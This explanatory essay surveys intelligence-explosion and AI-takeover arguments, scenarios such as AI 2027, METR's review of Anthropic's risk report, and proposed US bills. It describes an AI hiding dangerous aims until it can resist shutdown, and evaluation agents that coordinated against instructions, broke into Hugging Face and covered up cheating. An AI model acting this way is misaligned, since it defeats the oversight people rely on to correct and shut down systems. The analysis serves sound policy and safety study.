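Bostrom first argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence might therefore care about nothing except making paperclips. If he is right, we can't count on a very intelligent machine to work out what is good and then do it. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and doesn't establish which goals developers are likely to give their systems, deliberately or by accident.

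He then argues that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system that aims to make paperclips would stop making them if people switched it off or gave it a different goal. It would therefore have a reason to protect itself and its goals, improve its abilities and acquire resources, even if it didn't value power for its own sake.

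A system with such aims would still have to be strong enough to defeat all opposition. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In his scenario, an AI system improves itself until it far surpasses its makers. It behaves well while it is weak, because otherwise its makers would correct it or shut it down. It prepares in secret and acts openly only when resistance would fail. This could make AI systems hard to test, because a safe system and a patient, dangerous one might behave the same way.

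The speed of the change from human-level AI to superintelligence strongly affects whether one system could dominate the world. If the leading developer is six months ahead and its AI makes this change in a week, no rival will have anything comparable. If the change takes ten years, rivals will reach each stage about six months after the leader, and governments will have years to respond. No single system could then easily dominate the world, although several well-matched systems might still cooperate against people.

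Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the systems produced by a fast feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She is describing what the systems could do, and a conflict would also require them to have aims that conflict with people's. Sienicki and Sienicki mention mathematical results showing that the best strategies in some models tend to gain power or keep options open. A trained AI system won't necessarily find or follow those strategies.

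Several kinds of protection would also have to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki list alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery. A failure of alignment wouldn't lead to a takeover if evaluators noticed it and the developer withdrew the system. But the protections may not fail independently, because a system that could deceive its evaluators might also be able to deceive the people who decide whether to intervene.

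Some of these failures occurred on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

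Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* acknowledges that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. That may be true, but if Bostrom is right it doesn't matter, because his argument doesn't require volition in any deep sense. The agents gained access they weren't supposed to have while pursuing an ordinary aim. But unlike the system in Bostrom's scenario, they showed no sign of seeking lasting control, and people discovered what they had done.

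### Why METR thought the risk was still low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in detail that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that people didn't intend. The company judged that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If the company was wrong, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

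In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

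Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't have the access to internal data and staff that METR had for its later study of AI research at the company. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but made no redactions.

They rated the risk low because the models had limited capabilities, and that reason matters more than the rating. Limited capability protects people only while it lasts, and an intelligence explosion would remove that protection first. If safeguards and alignment training improved more slowly than the models did, the same reasoning could lead to a much higher risk rating a year later.

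### A few people ruling through AI

AI could also help a small group, such as the leaders of a company, a government or an army, take decisions away from everyone else. They would first need control of the most capable systems, and would then use them to replace the people whose cooperation they had needed before.

A president who orders an illegal crackdown needs soldiers to carry it out, officials to organise it and technicians to keep the communications running, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems did this work, there could be nobody left to refuse. Tom Davidson and two colleagues discussed this danger in Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They were concerned about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

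Making AI more obedient wouldn't solve this problem, and might make it worse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that harmful use can begin with a system that works exactly as its user intended. Such a system needs little autonomy and no hostile aims of its own. For the harm to occur, courts, legislatures, shareholders or the press have to fail in their oversight of the rulers.

Some people already regard concentrated power as the main danger of AI. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, considers fears of a machine takeover a distraction from the power of a few technology companies, and cites an estimate that four firms control 90% of computing power. This gives them far less power than a government has, since they still depend on employees, customers, electricity suppliers and the law. But it means that few people would have to agree before one of these firms used the most capable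 systems for political ends.

If a few people rule by using AI, it is wrong to say that AI "takes over decision-making", because people still choose the goals. The phrase could become accurate later, since a ruler who relied on AI for information, advice and enforcement might gradually lose the ability to overrule it, and the ruler's subjects would no longer be able to help. A fast explosion would make rule by a few more likely, because it could give one organisation a large lead before others could respond, but power could also concentrate more slowly.

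The table compares the four routes, using the conditions from the start of this section.

| Route | Source of authority or means | Aims that differ from most people's | Oversight that fails | Does "takes over" fit? | Dependence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation inside AI companies | Managers who want to save time | Possibly those of the AI | Human review of research | Not at first | High |
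| Gradual disempowerment | Competition between organisations | Those that institutions reward | Elections, markets and laws | The result, but not the process | Low |
| Seizure of control | The AI's own actions | Those of the AI | Testing, containment and shutdown | Yes | Very high |
| Rule by a few people | Control of the most capable AI | Those of the rulers | Checks on the rulers | No, unless the rulers lose control too | Moderate to high |

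The routes could also combine. Managers who delegate research give AI systems access that would be useful for seizing control, and a society that depends on AI would find it hard to switch the systems off. Unauthorised copies would make shutting them down even harder.

### Intelligence, power and slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think discussions of superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of their tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to human power in a similar way, as long as people don't give AI systems too much power of their own.

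Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be slow. Electric motors didn't transform factories until owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised work, which took decades. Hospitals, banks and courts have strong reasons to be careful with AI, and the law often requires them to be. In the meantime, people can control AI with methods engineers already use, such as audits, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs. They expect much of people's future work to consist of this kind of control.

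This is a strong objection to any story in which a machine rules the world the day after it becomes superintelligent. Even some people at AI companies accept part of it. Conitzer quotes Favaro and Clark's remark that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

The objection is weaker for delegation inside AI companies. A laboratory can let AI run its experiments without waiting for customers, factories or regulators to adapt, so decisions about AI research could pass to machines while the rest of the economy changed little. Gradual disempowerment could also happen even if adoption is slow, because it could take place over decades. People often exercise control through the slow parts of a society, such as safety trials and public consultations, and if these hold back a profitable technology, its owners will press to shorten them.

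Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that businesses also have reasons to keep control, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. This is a good answer when the mistakes are visible and the company pays for them, but a weaker one when a system performs well and the harm falls on other people. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, for example, every firm might benefit from replacing its workers while people as a whole lose influence.

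Writers at Breakthrough Journal, who have long criticised predictions of environmental catastrophe, agree that technologies face more obstacles in the real world than in spreadsheets and science fiction. They worry mainly about governments and criminals using AI as a tool. That concern supports the worry that a few people could seize power with a machine's help, but counts against the idea of a machine seizing power for itself.

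### Has any of this been observed?

El Louadi objects that nobody has observed any step in the sequence from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, sixty years after Good proposed the idea. He argues that attempts at self-improvement level off after one or two cycles, and that human researchers came up with every major new AI design from 2023 to 2025. He also notes that annual spending on AI R&D grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

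The test scores are weak evidence, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weaker evidence than they seem. For most of that time no machine could write a useful program, so even people who believed in an intelligence explosion wouldn't have expected one then.

Some of the claims El Louadi made in November 2025 no longer hold. METR's later study of Anthropic suggests that AI is now speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed that agents can coordinate against their instructions. But nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, an AI system that people couldn't eventually stop, or self-improvement that sustains itself without growing outside inputs. Anyone who predicts that AI will seize control is still relying on theory for the most important steps.

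His objection is much weaker against the other routes. People have already begun delegating research to machines, although they can still reverse this. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an explosion or a superintelligence, and companies already let software make many decisions about hiring, trading and logistics. El Louadi himself counts lost jobs and concentrated power among the harms already observable. No one has proven that any of these changes would become permanent.

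## How forecasters, companies and governments use the concept

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so people who want to plan for one write scenarios. Scenarios are more specific than definitions because their writers have to decide what starts the explosion, which improvements lead to further ones, how fast it happens and who is in charge at the end. Lawmakers have to be even more precise, because companies need to know whether they are breaking the law.

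### Hard and soft takeoff

Older scenarios usually feature a single program. In one common version, an AI of roughly human ability concludes that molecular nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom, would help it most. It gains access to computers across the internet and uses them to design a microscopic machine that can assemble almost anything. It has the machine built with manufacturing equipment it can reach online. The new machines turn a large mass of bedrock into a supercomputer, which the AI uses to test hundreds of designs for its own reasoning until it becomes a superintelligence.

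A hard takeoff is a leap from roughly human ability to superintelligence that is over before people can do much about it. The idea is that once machines do the thinking, progress depends on the speed of transistors, which switch billions of times a second, rather than neurons, which fire a few hundred times a second at most. A soft takeoff reaches the same physical limits more slowly. Writers have never agreed on a dividing line, so some might call a two-year takeoff soft and others might call it hard.

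The program in the bedrock story has to be good at computing, chemistry and manufacturing before it gets very far, so it must be close to general AI from the start. It designs its assembler from a knowledge of physics, apparently without years of failed experiments, which is probably the least believable step. Its early gains come mostly from acquiring computers, and it redesigns its own mind only later.

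More recent scenarios usually take place inside an AI company. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a model that outperforms the company's top researchers at improving AI. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so the company could then run many copies on the chips it used for training. The company gives it chips, electricity and a research problem, so the model doesn't have to escape or invent nanotechnology.

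A takeoff inside a company would probably take longer than a few days. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a new training run, a company could complete only about four rounds a year. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training, which is much quicker, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

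### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a takeoff of this kind in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that more computing power and better algorithms were each making AI training about three times as effective every year. He extended these trends and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

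That would trigger the intelligence explosion. Companies could then run many millions of automated researchers, which might make ten years of progress at the old pace within a year, making algorithms about 100,000 times as efficient. Aschenbrenner thought obstacles such as a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the explosion but not prevent it.

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, in a project like the Manhattan Project, because he thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Those dates have not passed, but the government has so far chosen a looser arrangement. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary testing of leading models and early government access to them. Officials had reportedly also discussed buying stakes in the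 companies, which would bring the government somewhat closer to the role Aschenbrenner expected.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. It expresses the strength of the loop as a multiplier, which is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI's help than without it.

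The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, about 2 by the end of that year and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any person, but the multiplier only rises to 4, because programming is just one part of research. By September its AI is also better than any human researcher, and the multiplier reaches 50. OpenBrain is then running 300,000 copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person, the equivalent of 15 million people. They would achieve far more if they weren't short of computing power for experiments.

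Evidence then emerges that the AI is misaligned, and a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using it, and the AI systems eventually take control and kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee switches to a system that people can understand better, and the resulting superintelligence stays obedient to the committee, so even the happier ending gives a handful of people enormous power.

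When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, but their median forecasts were later. By the end of 2025, they had a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier model had. They had become less confident that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the programming. When they checked their predictions for 2025, they found that AI had progressed at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

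The evidence from 2026 looks better for the scenario. METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is close to the scenario's multiplier of 2 at the end of 2026. However, the two numbers measure different things. METR measured test scores instead of progress in algorithms, and its baseline was an earlier period in which AI was already helping a little. In August, Anthropic's own estimate was still below 2.

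A multiplier of 2 also does little to test the scenario's most important claim, that the multiplier could go from 4 to 50 in six months, because a weak loop that soon levels off could produce a similar multiplier in December 2026. If no company has an AI that outperforms the best programmers and researchers by late 2027, the scenario's dates will have been wrong, but the jump could still happen later.

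### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published in March 2025, is about how a fast takeoff would affect the rest of the world. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Their basic calculation multiplies two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the supply of chips to run models on was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of AIs doing research to grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Suppose that people and AI each do half of the world's research. A year later, people would be doing slightly more, AI would be doing 25 times as much, and the total would be about 13 times as large.

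This calculation doesn't assume that AI will build better AI. Human engineers could keep the two trends going by making models more efficient to run and buying more chips. Research in general would still accelerate enormously, causing a technology explosion without an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their figure of 25 is probably too low, partly because it counts only the number of AI researchers and ignores how much more capable each one might become.

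They allow for some of today's trends slowing. They think the computing power used in the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before electricity supplies and other limits constrain it, and that better algorithms might add a factor of 1,000. Together, over ten years, these gains would average about fivefold a year, roughly half the recent rate.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates why the speed matters by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, with 20 minutes for President Kennedy to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that with only a day to decide, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled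 with far more risks".

People and institutions wouldn't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to deal with new weapons, the risk that AI or its owners might seize power, the legal status of digital minds and claims to resources in space. AI might also distort public debate, though it could improve it.

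MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave all such problems to a superintelligence that shares our aims, because some will come up before it exists and some solutions are possible only beforehand. For example, countries might sign an agreement to share power while none of them knows who will build superintelligence first, but a country that already has it would gain little by signing. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies now, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

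The weak point in their forecast is the step from research effort to technology. They acknowledge that AI can speed up mathematics or software much more easily than fields that depend on slow experiments. Their century of progress might therefore mean two centuries' worth in computer science but only twenty years' worth in drug development.

### A warning from the companies and their critics

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, matters partly because of who wrote it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned about AI for years, and academics in economics, philosophy and law. They also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, as Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Many of the rules they propose would apply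 mainly to leading AI companies such as these, so the paper is hard to dismiss as an attack by outsiders.

Chan and colleagues focus on an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. The trigger is AI that can do AI research as well as a human expert and costs no more to run than today's models. They estimate how many such researchers OpenAI could run. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing these gives 20 million researchers, though the true number could easily be ten times lower or higher.

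Progress would then accelerate only if the returns to research effort, *r* (λ divided by β in Jones's model), were above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. With the averages of λ and β from those fields, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

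This calculation shows what could happen if AI had already automated all of the research and there were no shortages of computing power or data. The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain, and for two of the three fields the likely range extends well below 1. They share a weakness with Eth and Davidson's comparison, because they come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips. Chan and colleagues mention all of these problems and conclude only that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it.

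The table compares the scenarios.

| Scenario | Trigger | Loop | Speed | Who decides at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | AI of roughly human ability | It acquires computers, then redesigns itself | Hard takeoff | The AI |
| *Situational Awareness* | AI that can replace AI researchers | Automated researchers improve algorithms | Ten years of progress in algorithms in one year | The US government |
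| *AI 2027* | AI that outperforms the best programmers, then the best researchers | AI improves algorithms inside one company | From 4 to 50 times normal speed in six months | AI in one ending, a small committee in the other |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | AI research effort that rivals people's | More and better AI speeds up all technology | A century of technology in a decade | Open: people, a few rulers or AI |
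| Chan and colleagues | AI that matches experts at AI research | Better software makes the AI workforce larger and more capable | Ten times normal speed after about 17 months | Open: depends on oversight |

Three of these scenarios involve progress at about ten times the normal speed, but the kind of progress differs. Aschenbrenner means progress in algorithms, Chan and colleagues mean the overall quality of AI software, and MacAskill and Moorhouse mean technology as a whole.

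### What Chan and colleagues want governments to do

Chan and colleagues' first group of proposals would give governments more information about what happens inside AI companies. A company can use its best models for research long before it sells them, so outsiders may not notice that an explosion has begun. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their software is improving, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, and want companies to report incidents involving internal models. Olson writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most of them aren't known to have caused real harm.

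The second group would let governments slow an explosion down or steer it. Companies might have to meet safety conditions before continuing, keep automated research on networks disconnected from the internet, or accept what Chan and colleagues call a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Data centres might need a way to pause particular research jobs. Countries could share information about incidents and develop ways to check that others were keeping to an agreement. Without such checks, each would fear that its rivals were secretly racing ahead.

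The third group of preparations concerns everyone else. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and a loss of control over AI. They would also pay for defences against engineered diseases, and give courts, legislatures and citizens' groups AI tools good enough to detect abuses of power. Most of this has to be done early, because laws, institutions and vaccine factories can take years to put in place.

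The reporting proposals seem the easiest to justify, because they would be useful even if no intelligence explosion happened. Limits on research are riskier. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could allow a government to hold back every company except the one it favours. Limits would also delay any benefits from the AI.

The reports are meant partly to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, but Chan and colleagues admit in a note that nobody has yet worked out a precise test for one. This gap affects all three groups. Doubling the old speed clearly doesn't turn "years into months" and a 50-fold increase clearly does, but an inspector who found a company moving at four times its old speed would have no agreed way to tell whether to raise the alarm.

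### The bill to ban superintelligence

Politicians were also writing their own definitions by September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a UK bill has a similar aim.

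Sanders and Casar, who sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, changed their definition of the term within three weeks. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That would have covered general AI, and perhaps some systems that already existed. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the AI had to exceed human performance across most domains, which is much closer to Bostrom's definition. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, however narrow its other abilities.

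The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders covers the idea of an intelligence explosion in its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, owning, funding or using a system with even one of these characteristics, including inside a company. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list also includes a system's capacity to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction and to modify its own functions.

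The imagined company that made five years of progress in six months would break this law in January, when its systems took over most of its research, even if progress hadn't begun to accelerate and the managers were still in charge. The bill would therefore stop an explosion earlier than any law that defined one by its speed. It would also cover much that has nothing to do with an explosion, such as a system that deceives people but is useless at research.

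Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw the models that leading companies use today. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". This strongly supports Reason's argument, but the bill's wording is ambiguous. If "automate the process" means doing all of the research, no current model qualifies, and the ban would depend on whether AI that roughly doubles the speed of progress "greatly" accelerates it. If it means doing any substantial part, Reason is right. Companies would want to know which reading a court would choose, because reckless violations could bring prison sentences of up to 20 years.

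The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would instead generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust each year. This is easier to apply than a list of abilities, because a company knows how much computing power it has used. But it would work poorly in an intelligence explosion driven by software. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, an annual adjustment can keep up. If progress became ten times as fast, the requirement would fall almost 60,000-fold between adjustments, and a company could build a far more capable system without coming near the threshold. The ban on precursor characteristics would still apply to that system, but enforcing it would require someone to notice what the system could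 do.

### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In early November, the day after METR published its study of Anthropic, Casar wrote "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. Casar later told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress and might even attract some Republicans. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, had already planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

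The effect of a narrow bill would depend almost entirely on how it defines recursive self-improvement, and Casar has not yet provided a definition. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. Reason found that the larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. Common Dreams describes the process Casar wants to target as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input". Under that definition, the ban would cover very little at present, because people still set the priorities at the leading companies. A company could also comply by having a manager approve each new model, even if the manager had no real influence on it.

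A ban on recursive self-improvement in the broad sense would cover too much. Ord includes cases where people do almost all of the work and AI only helps, so a ban using his definition would make it illegal for an engineer to ask a model to fix an error in training software. A workable law would need to draw a line between the narrow and broad meanings. For example, it could limit the share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision, which Anthropic already measures. But a company could report a lower share by adding supervisors who rarely intervene.

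The bills' prospects have improved since September, when Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gave the larger bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won the midterm elections, and *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that Casar will again lead the party's progressive caucus and meet the incoming Speaker every week. The bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Trump could also veto them. He told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

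Trump has also made the vocabulary harder to use. He said that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A federal document about "super intelligence" may now be about an ordinary chatbot, while the bill to ban superintelligence covers machines that outperform people in most fields.

Company leaders partly agree with the bill's sponsors. According to Transformer, Anthropic has called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, and has warned that recursive self-improvement could be closer than many people believe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked developers to pace their advances, and MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. But they want to slow down together, and none has a strong reason to go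 first. Casar argues that a federal agency, not the company itself, should decide how much risk a company takes with other people's lives.

### Limits on speed, and human direction

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Automated research would remain legal within those limits. Such a limit resembles the speed limit that Chan and colleagues suggest, and it fits their definition of an explosion better than a ban on self-improvement does.

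Such a limit would apply whatever caused the growth, even if a company had only bought more chips. That may be an advantage, since society would have just as little time to adapt. The difficulty is choosing a measure, because the same progress can look explosive in task length and slight in test scores. A model could therefore be far above one limit and well below another.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after the law passed. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast in about the same time. If that calculation were right and Congress passed the law on the day a company fully automated its research, the limits would take effect too late to prevent much.

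Some other bills would measure self-improvement before trying to control it. The AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, as published by Congress.wiki, would require a report to Congress on the results of a testing programme. The report would cover self-replication, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development separately, whereas Techopedia's definition combines them. S. 4656, a 2026 Senate bill published by GovInfo, lists automated research towards more powerful AI as "materially concerning" model behaviour, along with deception and the evasion of safeguards. Automated research counts as concerning under the bill even if it hasn't accelerated anything yet.

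In a speech on 30 November 2026, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that people must always stay in control. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

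Burnham's tipping point resembles the definition that Field and colleagues gave their interviewees, in which the process no longer needs people. It would cover AI that improved itself slowly with nobody in charge, which a speed threshold would miss. But it wouldn't cover the imagined company while its managers were really directing the work, even though AI there was advancing at ten times the normal speed. Even if the managers fully controlled their systems, people outside the company would have only six months to adjust to five years of change.
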